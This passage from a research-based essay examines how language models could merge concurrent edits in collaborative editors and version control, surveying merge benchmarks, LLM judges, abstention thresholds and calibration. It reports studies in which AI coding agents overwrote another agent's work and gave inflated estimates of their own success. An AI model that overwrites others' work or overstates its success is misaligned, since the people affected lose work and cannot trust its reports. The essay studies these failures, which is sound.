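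Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that a test can easily miss the problem. With one small model, batching disturbed the calculations at more than half the steps when the text was 256 tokens long, and at none when it was 512 tokens long. In the tests where they counted changed tokens, every change came from a step at which the top two candidates were nearly tied. Merging probably produces many near-ties, because often nothing in the versions being merged favours one order of two additions over the other.

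### Determinism without associativity

Even if every copy ran a deterministic model, the guide to the house would still end up with two spellings, because the rule that produced them contained no randomness. Setting the temperature to 0 therefore addresses Gentle's objection only in part, at best. Another participant in the discussion made this point by asking whether a model would give the same result for both ways of grouping three edits.

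Gillespie's paper describes a way around this. The copies exchange people's original contributions, never merged results, and each copy keeps the whole set. Combining sets obeys all three laws. For example, {A, B} combined with {C} is the same set as {A} combined with {B, C}, and receiving B twice adds nothing. Each copy then sorts the contributions by a fingerprint calculated from their content and runs one function over the sorted list. For the guide, the model would always see Alice's, Bob's and Carol's versions together, in the same order, and would never work from a merge that had already lost Bob's correction.

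Gillespie proves that the copies converge if the function is deterministic and every machine uses the same type of processor instructions, the same library versions and the same rounding. Convergence then depends on determinism instead of associativity. For text, every author would need the same model on nearly the same hardware, and nobody could update it alone. Someone returning after a month offline with last month's model would get a different document from everyone else. Merging text also has a problem that merging network weights does not, because the model has to run again over the whole set whenever a late contribution arrives, and it may reword a paragraph that people have since read, quoted or edited.

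### A central server

The other common reply in 2024 was that most editors have a server anyway. When an author comes online, their offline edits go to the server, where a model merges them into the current text, and the server sends the result to everyone. This does solve convergence, even if a second run of the model would produce different text, because the model runs once per merge and every copy receives the same output.

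Gentle answered that these algorithms are meant to work without such a server, and that requiring one is a big step backwards. This objection matters to people who want to exchange edits directly, or to keep merging after the company behind the server has closed. It matters less for the many products that already depend on a server. The scheme in *Lies I was Told About Collaborative Editing, Part 2*, an essay on why the editor Moment doesn't use a popular CRDT library, gives each document a single authority that holds the text and a version number. A client sends its changes along with the last version it has seen. If that version is out of date, the client must fetch the newer changes, redo its own on top of them and resend.

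The result still depends on the order in which edits reach the server. If Alice's deletion arrives first, then Bob's correction and then Carol's rewrite, the guide ends up with "color". If Carol's rewrite arrives before Bob's correction, it ends up with "colour". Everyone sees the same sentence, but its spelling depends on whose train left the tunnel first. The server could wait and give the model all three versions at once, but it can't detect whether a fourth author is still offline.

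Agreeing on an order also doesn't guarantee that the edits will do what people wanted. Vlcn's *A Framework for Convergence* describes a list from which two users delete the same item at the same moment. If the program records each edit as "delete the item at position 3", applying both removes two items from every copy. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) tested a server that rejects an AI agent's edit if the text the agent read has since changed, so the agent has to reread it and redo the edit. This stopped agents from silently overwriting each other. But when several agents wrote into one shared text, every agent's contribution survived, including the ones that disagreed. A language model acting as judge found contradictions in all of the results, compared with 85.6% when later edits simply replaced earlier ones.

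A language model is also too slow for live typing, because a person who presses a key expects to see the letter at once and can't wait for a model on a server to approve it. The participant who proposed the server therefore wanted to use the model only for people returning from offline work. An ordinary CRDT would handle live typing, where edits rarely clash because people see each other's changes almost immediately. Even then, the text may change while the model is working. If the model read version 12 and the document has reached version 15 by the time it answers, its output has to be merged with the edits made since version 12.

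### The model as another editor

Several participants, including some who had disagreed about servers, largely agreed that an ordinary algorithm should combine the edits that don't overlap and mark the passages where edits do. A model can then read a marked passage and propose a replacement, which enters the document like any edit a person types.

One computer runs the model once and sends the others the characters it inserted and deleted. The model then doesn't need to obey the three laws, because they apply to the merge and not to what people write. No one expects two human editors to resolve a conflict in the same words. Since the other computers never run the model, the chip, the batch and the temperature no longer affect convergence.

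The developer who posts as antics, whose essay started the discussion, tried models on merge conflicts and found that they mostly fixed them in ways no algorithm could. But antics did not think models replace merge algorithms, partly because a model generally needs a diff, a list of what each side changed, to give sensible results. Gentle thought a CRDT could supply a better diff than git because it stores every keystroke and which edits each author had seen. In 2024 Gentle knew of nobody who had built a CRDT for text that marked conflicts in this way.

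Bram Cohen's *Manyana* (2026) demonstrates such a system in about 470 lines of Python. Its merge always succeeds and gives the same result whatever the merge order, and it flags edits that touch each other. In Cohen's example, one person deletes a function while another adds a logging line inside it. Git shows an empty block next to the whole function, and the reader has to work out what happened. Manyana labels the lines before and after the new one as deleted by left, and the new line as added by right. Those labels would at least give a model the information that the conflict is between a deletion and an addition.

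A commenter on *CRDTs merge concurrent edits. Why not concurrent creation?* (2026), a post about the CRDT library Loro, presented two alternatives: keep the ambiguity and let the users decide, or have a language model guess what both authors intended. If the document marks the ambiguity, this choice can be made later. Either a person or a model can resolve it, and a person can reject the model's proposal while the original edits are still there.

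This arrangement can miss semantic conflicts between distant passages, though, because the algorithm marks only edits that touch or are close together. Without a mark, nothing prompts anyone to call the model. A model could read the whole document after every merge and propose corrections as ordinary edits, but it would then have to find conflicts as well as resolve them.

### When two people resolve the same conflict

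Suppose the guide to the house uses an ordinary CRDT with marks. After all three edits arrive, Alice's deletion has removed the original characters, leaving only what Bob and Carol typed: "were", "u" and "until 2019". The algorithm marks the passage. Alice and Carol both open the document, and each of their editors uses a model to repair the passage before receiving the other's repair. Alice's model writes "The walls were a dull colour until 2019." Carol's writes "Until 2019, the walls were a dull colour."

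Each editor records its repair as deleting the fragments and inserting a sentence. The deletions cause no trouble because they refer to the same characters, and deleting a character twice has the same effect as deleting it once. But both insertions survive, so the guide now contains two versions of the repaired sentence. A deterministic model would not have prevented this duplication. Even if both models had written the same sentence, it would appear twice, because the characters in each copy would have different identifiers.

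The algorithm could mark the doubled sentence as a new conflict, but if both editors again call a model automatically, both can again repair it at once. Gentle therefore wanted branch merging to be part of the CRDT, so that two people who merge at the same time still converge. Another participant preferred to leave resolution to the editor, and thought the hard part was recording that a conflict is settled. In the forum thread *Manyana - Same/Same/Different?*, a commenter defending Pijul's approach argues that resolutions must be basic operations of the data structure, and criticises Manyana for not having them yet. Without them, a resolution can't move correctly when someone replays the changes on top of a newer version.

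One way to do this would be to compute each mark's identifier from the edits that clashed, so that it is the same in every copy. Alice's and Carol's repairs would then both include the identifier of the mark they settle, and each copy could detect that the two conflict. A fixed rule could keep one, much as Peritext picks one of two highlight colours. That seems acceptable when models proposed both repairs. If Carol had written her sentence herself, the rule should probably prefer it to the model's, so the document has to record which repair a person wrote.

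The case is simpler with a server that checks versions, which accepts whichever repair arrives first and rejects the other as out of date. The second editor fetches the new text, finds that the mark is gone, and can drop its own repair.

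## How often does a model's merge match the one the developers chose?

Public repositories preserve many old merges, including the text that developers committed after a conflict. Researchers can rebuild such a conflict, give it to a model without the committed text, and check whether the model produces the same text, which is called a developer match. In a 2026 test on nearly 8,000 conflicts, the best model matched the developers in 62.5% of the Java conflicts and 52.6% of the conflicts across all 11 languages. That model came out in 2025, and results for newer models come from much smaller tests.

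### Merge-Bench

Schesch and Ernst built this test, Merge-Bench, from 7,938 conflicts in 1,439 GitHub repositories. They replayed old merges with git, including merges on branches that developers later deleted, and kept conflicts that git reported. They took an average of only 5.5 conflicts per repository so that no single project would dominate. The model receives the left, base and right versions with up to 20 lines of the surrounding file on either side, and nothing else from the project.

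A program finds the developers' resolution by locating the lines around the conflict in the committed file and taking whatever is between them. This doesn't work if those lines are missing or occur twice, so Schesch and Ernst dropped such conflicts. They also dropped any conflict in which one of the versions or the resolution was longer than 20 lines, and any in which the resolution was longer than left, base and right combined, since the developers had probably added new code. They acknowledge that the size limit may have removed some of the hardest conflicts and made the results too high.

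They counted matches in two ways. The strict count requires identical text, while the looser one ignores comments and most differences in spacing.

| Model | Java, identical text | Java, looser count | All languages, identical text | All languages, looser count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.7% | 62.5% | 47.1% | 52.6% |
| LLMergeJ | 48.8% | 58.9% | not tested | not tested |
| o3 Pro | 46.1% | 54.3% | 39.2% | 45.1% |
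| Claude Opus 4 | 44.4% | 51.2% | 40.3% | 44.8% |
| Grok 4 | 33.4% | 39.7% | 27.7% | 31.7% |

In the other cases, the model either wrote something different or left the conflict in place, which the prompt allowed. Java, PHP and Python were among the easiest languages and C was among the hardest, but the models ranked similarly in all of them.

The four commercial models all date from 2025, so the table is a poor guide to what current models can do. They had probably also seen many of the answers, since Schesch and Ernst think it almost certain that companies trained them on the files committed to the repositories. The repositories don't contain the conflicts themselves, which git creates during a merge. LLMergeJ, a small model that Schesch and Ernst trained on Java conflicts, beat three of the four commercial models. This suggests that scores depend on familiarity with how developers usually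 resolve conflicts, as well as on general programming skill.

The rates are per conflict, and a programmer often faces several in one merge. If matches were independent, Gemini 2.5 Pro would match the developers' choices on all three of three Java conflicts only 24% of the time.

*ConGra* (2024) is an older and larger collection, with 44,948 conflicts in C, C++, Java and Python, sorted into seven categories. In its tests, general models such as Llama 3 8B did better than models specialised for code. But as Schesch and Ernst point out, it counts a merge as correct if any one of its measures of similarity to the developers' text exceeds 80%. Suppose the developers committed `return price * count * 0.9 + shipping;` in the online shop's `Order` class. A merge that subtracted the shipping cost instead of adding it would differ in one character out of 38, so it would count as correct.

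Zhang and colleagues checked by hand whether such similarity indicates an acceptable merge. They took 300 of their system Rover's merges of *ConGra* conflicts: 100 that were at least 66% similar to the developers' text, 100 between 33% and 66% similar, and 100 below 33%. A merge passed if the file had no syntax errors and behaved the same as the developers' version. The number that passed was 78 in the most similar group, 59 in the middle group and two in the least similar group. Merges with low similarity therefore almost always failed, but more than a fifth of the most similar merges also failed.

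### Comparing meaning instead of text

Shen tested whether merges by two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, meant the same as the developers' merges. The conflicts came from ConflictBench, which Shen and Meng published in 2024. It contains 180 conflicts, each from a different open-source Java project, and records what five traditional merge tools did with them. People also labelled each conflict as true or false. In a true conflict, the two changes are incompatible and someone has to choose. A good tool should be able to merge a false conflict, like the two added lines `x = 1;` and `z = 43;`.

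Both models attempted the 93 conflicts that ConflictAgent could rebuild. Shen could reliably extract the developers' answer for only 67 of these, including 49 true conflicts. The table gives the results for those 49.

| Merger | Graded answers | Matches | Share of graded answers | Share of all 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47 | 29 | 61.7% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49 | 27 | 55.1% | 55.1% |
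| AutoMerge | 38 | 18 | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| JDime | 31 | 17 | 54.8% | 34.7% |
| IntelliMerge | 27 | 13 | 48.1% | 26.5% |
| FSTMerge | 21 | 6 | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| KDiff3 | 4 | 2 | 50.0% | 4.1% |

KDiff3 compares lines, while the other four traditional tools use the program's structure. All five leave a conflict unresolved when their rules do not cover it, as KDiff3 did in 45 of the 49 cases. The models had to answer every time. If an unanswered conflict counts as a miss, GPT-5.4 leads JDime by 20 percentage points. If each is scored only on the conflicts it answered, the two are nearly equal. Shen concludes that the models do better because they answer every conflict, not because they are much more accurate.

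That comparison may understate the models' accuracy. The tools probably left the harder conflicts unresolved, so JDime's 54.8% would come from an easier set. A fairer test would compare the models with JDime on only the 31 conflicts JDime resolved. The sample is also small. With 49 conflicts, GPT-5.4's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 68%.

### How far to trust the judge

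Shen used a third language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge whether each proposed merge was an acceptable equivalent of the developers' merge. The model was given the conflict and both merges. It comes from a different company than the two models under test, because a model may favour answers from its own family.

Before using the judge on the models' merges, Shen tested it on 292 merges made by the traditional tools, for which ConflictBench already had human verdicts.

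| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| People accepted | 117 | 64 |
| People rejected | 0 | 111 |

The judge accepted 117 merges, and people accepted all of them too, so its precision (the share of its acceptances that people agreed with) was 100%. It rejected 64 of the 181 merges that people accepted, so its recall (the share of those 181 that it also accepted) was 64.6%.

Shen therefore treats the models' scores as lower bounds. If the judge was equally strict with GPT-5.4, people would have accepted about 85% of its merges instead of 55%. This estimate is rough, because some of the judge's rejections came from comparing extracts of different lengths, such as two lines of the developers' merge with 24 lines of a tool's. The same correction would raise the traditional tools' scores in proportion.

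The judge did not maintain this perfect record on the models' merges. It accepted four of the five answers that had failed ConflictAgent's structural checks, probably because it reads only the conflicting passage, not the complete file. It could therefore miss a repeated method header, which breaks the program only once ConflictAgent inserts the answer into the file. Traditional tools don't rewrite code freely, so their merges may have contained few such mistakes.

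At least three of the four broken merges were answers to true conflicts. Without them, the two models' combined rate on true conflicts falls from 58% to about 55%. The effect is small, but it means the scores are not strictly lower bounds.

### What simple rules achieve

Developers often resolve a conflict by keeping one side whole, so a program that always picks a side can score well without understanding either change. Shen included four simple rules for comparison: take left, take right, take the longer side, or keep both. In a conflict from the error-prone project, both models matched the developers' merge and none of the four rules did. In a conflict from mybatis-3, the developers had kept the right-hand version, so the take-right rule matched their merge, while both models wrote a reasonable but different one.

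*Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) tested such rules on changes that AI agents had submitted to public projects, using 1,469 conflicting passages from 162 merges. Always taking the later of the two submissions gave exactly the text that the project ended up with in 49.6% of the passages. Taking the earlier one did so in 28.4%, and keeping both in 12.8%. At least one of the three rules matched that text in 76.2% of the passages, but a program would still need a way to choose the right rule each time.

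Subramanian and colleagues did not run a language model on these conflicts. On Merge-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced text identical to the developers' merge in 47.1% of cases across all languages, slightly less often than the later-submission rule did on Subramanian and colleagues' conflicts. The two collections are too different to compare directly, but the similar figures show why a model's score should be reported alongside a simple rule's score on the same conflicts. Merge-Bench's published tables list only models, so they don't allow that comparison.

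Campos Junior and Murta compared MergeGen, a trained model, with SBCR, their untrained search program. On 2,439 Java conflicts that developers had resolved by combining existing lines, MergeGen reproduced the developers' merge exactly in 55% of cases and SBCR in 19.6%. MergeGen also did better in C#, JavaScript and TypeScript.

Some of MergeGen's success may come from memorization. Campos Junior and Murta found one conflict from a TypeScript project repeated many times in the training data, and suspected that the model had memorized the answer. But when they trained MergeGen on one collection of Java projects and tested it on another, its average similarity to the developers' merges fell only from 92.3% to 90.2%. Familiarity with particular projects therefore explains little of its lead.

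MergeGen, Gemini 2.5 Pro (on Java) and GPT-5.4 each matched the developers' merge in about 55% of conflicts, but the similarity is a coincidence because the tests differed. MergeGen was tested on conflicts that needed no new code, and Gemini on short conflicts of many kinds. GPT-5.4 had to match only the meaning of the developers' merge, but on conflicts that people had labelled as incompatible. MergeBERT's earlier reported scores were 63% to 68%, on another selection of conflicts.

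### What a developer match measures

A developer match means that the model correctly predicted what the person who merged did. Matching is usually related to the quality of the merge, but a model can match a bad merge or produce a good one that doesn't match.

One reason a model's merge may not match the developers' is that several merges may be equally good. Merge-Bench, like the reward used to train LLMergeJ, gives no credit for a correct merge if its code is written differently from the developers'. A judge that compares meaning can accept such a merge, but it will still reject one that behaves differently from the developers' version, even if that behavior would have suited everyone. In a conflict from the RxJava project, Shen found several proposed merges that were reasonable given the three versions but did not match the one the developers committed.

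The committed merge may also be wrong. Schesch and Ernst acknowledge this, as do Campos Junior and Murta, but neither pair estimates how often it happens. If a programmer drops a line by accident, a model's merge that keeps the line counts as a miss, and one that also drops it counts as a match.

Mori and Hashimoto (2026), in *On the Correctness of Software Merge*, propose a standard that does not depend on what developers did. A correct merge must follow the grammar of the programming language. It must also contain every edit that either author made and no others, and apply an edit only once if both authors made it. They illustrate this with a recipe:

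```
base    heat oil, fry chicken, add vegetables
left    heat oil, fry chicken, add soy sauce, add seasoning, add vegetables
right   heat oil, fry pork, add vegetables
```

Diff3 reports a conflict because the additions in the left version come directly after the step changed in the right version. Under Mori and Hashimoto's standard, the merge is to heat the oil, fry pork, add soy sauce and seasoning, and then add the vegetables. In tests on 43,774 files from Java projects, they found that even git's merge sometimes violated the standard without reporting a conflict. They also compared their tool's results with 2,582 merges by developers and found that some of the developers' merges violated it too.

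The developers of mybatis-3 broke the formal standard by discarding the left-hand version's edits. They may have had a good reason, such as the edits being out of date. In that case, the models were wrong to write something else. But the person merging may also have misunderstood the other change or preferred their own. Whatever the reason for dropping an edit, the formal standard counts the developers' merge as wrong and developer match counts it as right.

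The problem is greater when the person who merges wrote one of the two versions. If Alice resolves a conflict between her change and Bob's, the commit records how Alice thought the changes should fit together, and Bob may never have looked at the result. To find out whether a merge did what both authors wanted, a researcher would have to ask them both, which no one did in these studies.

### Agents that work on a whole repository

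Researchers can use tests to grade merges without relying on a developer's commit. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two AI agents separate requests to change the same project. In the main condition, neither agent knew about the other. The researchers then combined the agents' code and ran tests for both requests.

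Their collection has 155 pairs of requests. In complementary pairs, the two pieces of code must work together. One agent might write a function that returns a list while the other writes code that expects a dictionary. In contradictory pairs, both requests require changes to the same code, and a mechanical merge of the two solutions fails even though some code would satisfy both requests. In a simplified example, one user wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization and another wants it in descending order, so both agents rewrite the same line.

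The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests, on the 85 pairs that the researchers gave it.

| Arrangement | Contradictory pairs | Complementary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One agent receives both requests | 62% | 86% |
| A second agent starts from the first one's finished code | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents work separately, then git merges | 14% | 54% |
| Two agents work separately, then a model merges | 16% | 54% |

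Here the merging model was hardly better than git. It helped more when openly available models had written the code, raising success on contradictory pairs from 9% to 19% on average. But Mediratta and colleagues took this model from earlier work, apparently *CooperBench* (2026), whose researchers had trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) to resolve trivial conflicts. The bottom row is therefore weak evidence of how well a frontier model would merge edits.

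The second row comes closer, because Opus 4.8 has the whole repository, another agent's finished code and its own request, and it has to make its changes fit. It succeeded in about half of the contradictory pairs, without having seen the first agent's request. Its failures often harmed the first agent's work. It overwrote much of that work in 23% of contradictory cases, and the first request passed its tests in 37% of those runs, compared with 73% of the others.

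Mediratta and colleagues also gave some second agents the history of the first agent's edits, and overwriting rose from 15% to 30% of handovers. Their transcripts suggest that agents that could see who had made an edit often took it for a failed attempt at their own task and replaced it. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as an existing feature and built on it.

When complementary pairs failed after the agents had worked separately, the code usually merged without a conflict, but the two halves didn't match on a name, a function's parameters or the form of the data.

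### Conflicts that git does not report

Merge-Bench and ConflictBench contain only textual conflicts, so their success rates do not cover semantic conflicts that merge cleanly. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example of a program that reads prices from a database. One programmer adds a cache, a temporary store of recently used prices, and makes the existing update function remove old prices from it. Another programmer adds a function that updates many prices at once, but writes only to the database. Git merges both changes cleanly. If someone uses the new function to lower a price from 100 to 80, the program can still show 100.

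A program can look for such conflicts by generating tests and running each one on several versions. One test might read the price, lower it to 80 with the new function, and read it again:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Base | fails, because the new function does not exist |
| The version with the new function | passes |
| Merged version | fails, because the price is still 100 |

The pattern shows that something one author added no longer works after the merge. The hard part is generating the right test. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* reports that a system using older test generators found 9 of 29 known conflicts.

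Barbosa, Borba and Da Silva (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Semantic Conflict Detection via Unit Test Generation*, tried using language models to write the tests. In a follow-up, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Detecting Semantic Conflicts* (2026), they compared models from the Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen families with the older generators. No single model did better than the older generators, but several models together did, and they found three conflicts the earlier system had missed. Researchers can run these models on their own machines, so stronger commercial ones might find more.

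It is hard to say how common semantic conflicts are. Xia and colleagues took 417 pairs of accepted changes from the history of Django, a web framework written in Python, and had AI agents write each change again separately. They counted a failure only if a test passed with each change alone and failed with both. This happened in one of 834 runs. They had found many more failures with an earlier grading method, which ran both sets of tests on the combined code but only one set on each change alone. A change that broke the other task's tests by itself therefore looked like a conflict between the two.

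The rate is probably low largely because of which changes were chosen. Django's developers had reviewed and accepted all of them, and may have removed any incompatibility in the process. Xia and colleagues therefore also created conflicts on purpose. While GPT-5.5 wrote code that called one of 12 existing Django functions, a script renamed that function, gave it a new required argument or changed what it returned. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs, although each change worked alone.

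When the model received a short description of the other change, such as the function's new name, the combined code worked in 89 of 108 runs. That description was complete and accurate, which agents working in parallel can rarely count on. The rate in everyday work is presumably between 1 in 834 and 105 in 108. Xia and colleagues want to narrow that range using records of what parallel agents produce before anyone reviews or repairs it.

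## When should the model leave a conflict to the authors?

Abstaining, or leaving a conflict to people, is the better choice when a wrong merge would cost more than a right one is likely to save. Count a right merge as worth 1 and abstention as 0, since the authors are then no worse off than without the model. Let a wrong merge cost c. If the model's chance of being right is p, an attempt is worth on average

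```
p × 1 − (1 − p) × c
```

This is above 0 only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). At c = 1, the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. At c = 2, its chance of being right must exceed two thirds, and at c = 9 it must exceed 90%.

The harm from a wrong merge varies from one conflict to the next. In the online shop's `Order` class, the undeclared name `postage` only makes the build fail, while a total of 58.50 instead of 59 might reach customers before anyone notices.

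### Merge-Bench at a cost of two

Schesch and Ernst conclude that if a wrong merge is twice as bad as a right one is good, every model they tested does a programmer more harm than good. The table checks this for Java, using the looser count. Its last column is the first column minus twice the second.

| Model | Matched the developers | Wrote different code | Left the conflict | Matches among answers | Net value at c = 2, per 100 conflicts |
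|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.5% | 34.1% | 3.4% | 64.7% | −5.7 |
| LLMergeJ | 58.9% | 35.5% | 5.6% | 62.4% | −12.1 |
| o3 Pro | 54.3% | 35.1% | 10.6% | 60.7% | −15.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.2% | 27.6% | 21.2% | 65.0% | −4.0 |
| Grok 4 | 39.7% | 17.9% | 42.4% | 68.9% | +3.9 |

Grok 4, the only model whose answers matched more than two thirds of the time, has a slightly positive score. The conclusion holds for all the models if only identical text counts as right. It also holds across all 11 languages by either count, with Grok 4 scoring −10.1 by the looser count.

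These figures are too harsh because they count all different code as wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro would break even if about one in 18 of its different answers were good merges, and o3 Pro if about one in seven were. People had accepted more than a third of the merges that Shen's judge rejected, even though that judge compares meaning. Those merges came from other tools and conflicts, but if the share of good merges is similar here, all five models did more good than harm even at c = 2.

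### How often models abstained

Schesch and Ernst let the models abstain when unsure but did not tell them how serious a wrong merge would be, so the models had no common standard for how sure to be before merging. This may be why abstention rates ranged from 3.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 42.4% for Grok 4.

A weak model can be as reliable per answer as a strong one if it attempts only the easier conflicts. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, left 86.1% of the Java conflicts in place, but about 66% of the answers it did give matched the developers', about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Abstaining often doesn't guarantee reliable answers, however. R1 1.5B, an even smaller model, left 44% in place and matched the developers in 0.2% of cases.

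Some conflicts can still be worth answering when a model's average chance of being right is below two thirds. Suppose it faces two conflicts at c = 2, with a 90% chance of being right on one and 40% on the other. Its average is 65%, and answering both is worth −0.1. Answering only the first is worth +0.7, but the model can do that only if it can tell the two apart.

Training can also move the threshold. LLMergeJ received a reward of 0.1 for leaving a conflict in place and 1.0 for an exact match, so attempting a merge had the higher expected reward when the chance of a match was above roughly 10%. Half credit for near-identical code lowers this threshold slightly, and the rescaling of rewards within each group makes it less exact. Compared with abstaining, a right answer gained 0.9 and a wrong one lost 0.1, so the training in effect set c at one ninth. The share of conflicts left in place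 fell from 70.7% for the model that Schesch and Ernst started from to 5.6% for LLMergeJ after training.

Schesch and Ernst note that a different reward would make the model more cautious, as a different prompt would for the commercial models. The reward for abstaining would have to be two thirds to match c = 2, but the model would then also abstain on more of the conflicts that have several good merges.

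### Declaring a true conflict

In a variant of ConflictAgent, Shen lets the model abstain by declaring a true conflict, one in which someone has to choose. Both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so on a conflict from the Java project Matisse, which matched the human label. Shen counts this as a correct detection.

One case is weak evidence, particularly since people had labelled 136 of the 180 conflicts in the collection as true. A model that labelled every conflict true would match their labels about three quarters of the time. The label may also be a poor guide to when a model should answer. In Shen's main test, Gemini 3.5 Flash matched the developers on 11 of 18 false conflicts, almost the same share as on true ones.

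### Does stated confidence predict success?

A tool could prompt the model for a confidence figure and apply the threshold to it. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. ConflictAgent prompts for a confidence figure with each merge, but Shen does not compare these figures with the results. The available evidence comes from related tasks, mainly bug repair.

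In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks from real projects. Each model then reviewed its own finished changes in a separate run, without access to test results, and estimated the chance that the changes were correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
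| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Separation is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. It matters more here than the overconfidence, which is fairly easy to correct. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve to GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates and reduced the average error of those estimates from 0.42 to 0.01. But when estimates barely separate successes from failures, most corrected estimates must be close to the overall success rate of 35%. At c = 2, a tool that relied on them would abstain almost every time.

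Seeing a finished solution seemed to raise the models' estimates of success. In a task from the web browser qutebrowser, one model estimated a 45% chance of success before any code existed, because it would have to know an exact name from another program. After reading the finished change, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the change failed. All three models' estimates separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

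Asking the reviewer to look for bugs helped. For a one-line change to the website Open Library, which also failed, the ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later step would still drop the new field, and estimated 25%. Across all three models, the share of failed changes that received an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. But for GPT-5.2 Codex, the new instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad changes about equally, so the model was no better at telling them apart.

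Agreement between repeated runs is no more reliable as a sign of confidence. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had four models try to repair 50 bugs, five times each. GPT-5 submitted a repair in every run, and 44% of them passed the tests. For 19 of the bugs, all five of its repairs failed, and these repairs were far more similar to each other than repairs of unrelated bugs were. It had apparently misread the problem the same way each time.

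Mehta also gave the models reports of bugs that were already fixed, so the right response was to change nothing. Every model still edited the code in 60% to 90% of runs. In the main test, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a repair in only 70% of runs, and Mehta describes the lack of a repair in the others as honest abstention. That seems generous, because on the five bugs for which the model never submitted anything, it kept repeating the same commands, mostly until it ran out of steps.

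All of these models have successors, which may judge their own work better.

### Confidence in single tokens

A program can also measure a model's confidence without asking the model, by using the probability it assigned to each token as it wrote. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this with 14 open models, which repaired bugs and security flaws and made changes that reviewers requested.

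In these tests, the best measure overall was the lowest probability the model gave to any single token in its answer. The average over the whole answer is less useful because most of an edit is copied text, to which the model gives high probabilities. Suppose a merge of `Order` has 20 tokens, and the only real decision is whether to open a parenthesis before `price`. If the model gives that token 50% and each of the others 99%, the average is 97%. If it gives that token 90%, the average is 99%. The lowest probability changes much more, from 50% to 90%.

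Lin and colleagues turned each measure into an estimated chance of being right by fitting curves to earlier examples, then withheld every answer whose estimate fell below a chosen threshold. When CodeLlama 70B repaired bugs, the measures that average over the whole answer never gave an estimate above 0.44, so a tool using them would have withheld every answer at c = 2. Measures based on the least certain tokens worked up to a threshold of 0.73, which is enough for c = 2. A merge tool could fit its curves to a project's own past merges.

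A low probability can also mean that several answers are equally good. Lin and colleagues think this is why the averages ranked answers better on reviewers' requests, which often allow more than one solution. Equally good answers would also be common in merging. For the added lines `x = 1;` and `z = 43;`, the model might give each order a probability of about 50%, and the tool would abstain although either order is fine. The method also needs the token probabilities, which most commercial models do not provide.

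*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) aims to predict which parts of generated code will need changing. With such predictions, a tool could merge most of a passage and leave only the doubtful part for the authors to resolve.

### Keeping the conflict in the document

Leaving a conflict to the authors also has a drawback if they can't continue until they have resolved it. *Lazy Merging* (Schürmann and Steffen, 2022) argues that systems like git make whoever happens to start the merge resolve the conflict, often without knowing what the others wanted. That person may choose arbitrarily or discard a colleague's work.

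They propose storing the conflict in the document. In their example, Alice and Bob are drawing a flow chart of how a team tests software. One puts a box for unit tests between development and deployment, and the other puts a box for integration tests in the same place. After the merge, the arrows split and the chart shows both boxes. Alice adds another box elsewhere, then sends the chart to Bob with the conflict still in it, and Bob resolves it for both of them.

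The document consists of cells with permanent identifiers, for example the label of a box or the target of an arrow. If two people change the same cell concurrently, it keeps both values:

```
base     x = A
left     x = B
right    x = C
merged   x = {B, C}
```

Merging collects everyone's changes into one set, so it is commutative, associative and idempotent, as CRDTs require, and every copy shows the same conflict. Someone who has seen both conflicting values resolves the conflict by writing a new one. The history keeps the conflict as well as the resolution, unlike git's history.

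Schürmann and Steffen acknowledge that too many open conflicts would make a document incomprehensible. Their method also needs a special editor, because plain text has no place for permanent identifiers or alternative values. Part of the idea is already in use for program code. The version control system Jujutsu stores a conflict in the commit and lets the user resolve it at any later time, according to its design document *First-class conflicts*.

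The choice of cells determines which conflicts people see. In Schürmann and Steffen's scheme, deleting a box changes one cell and renaming it changes another. If Alice deletes a box while Bob corrects its label, the two edits merge without a conflict, and his correction presumably disappears with the box.

In *Semantic Conflict Model for Collaborative Data Structures* (Semenov and Aksenov, 2026), each edit lists the earlier edits it relies on, called its premises, and two edits conflict if one overrides a premise of the other. In the paper's example, a calendar has lunch for Alice and Bob at Bambi's from 1 pm to 1:30. Alice extends it to 2 pm, which she would not have done for another restaurant. Meanwhile, Bob moves it to Meadow's. The time and the place are separate fields, so an ordinary merge would combine the two changes. If Alice's edit lists the place as a premise, the system reports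 a conflict instead.

People settle such a conflict with a new edit that replaces the conflicting ones. They can cancel some of the old edits, reorder the rest or add something new. If two people settle the same conflict at once, the system keeps both resolutions and may treat them as a new conflict, so neither silently overwrites the other. Unlike lazy merging, Semenov and Aksenov's procedure pauses synchronization until a person or an automatic rule resolves the conflict. The procedure also depends on Alice, or her calendar program, recording that the place mattered.

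### A proposal instead of silence

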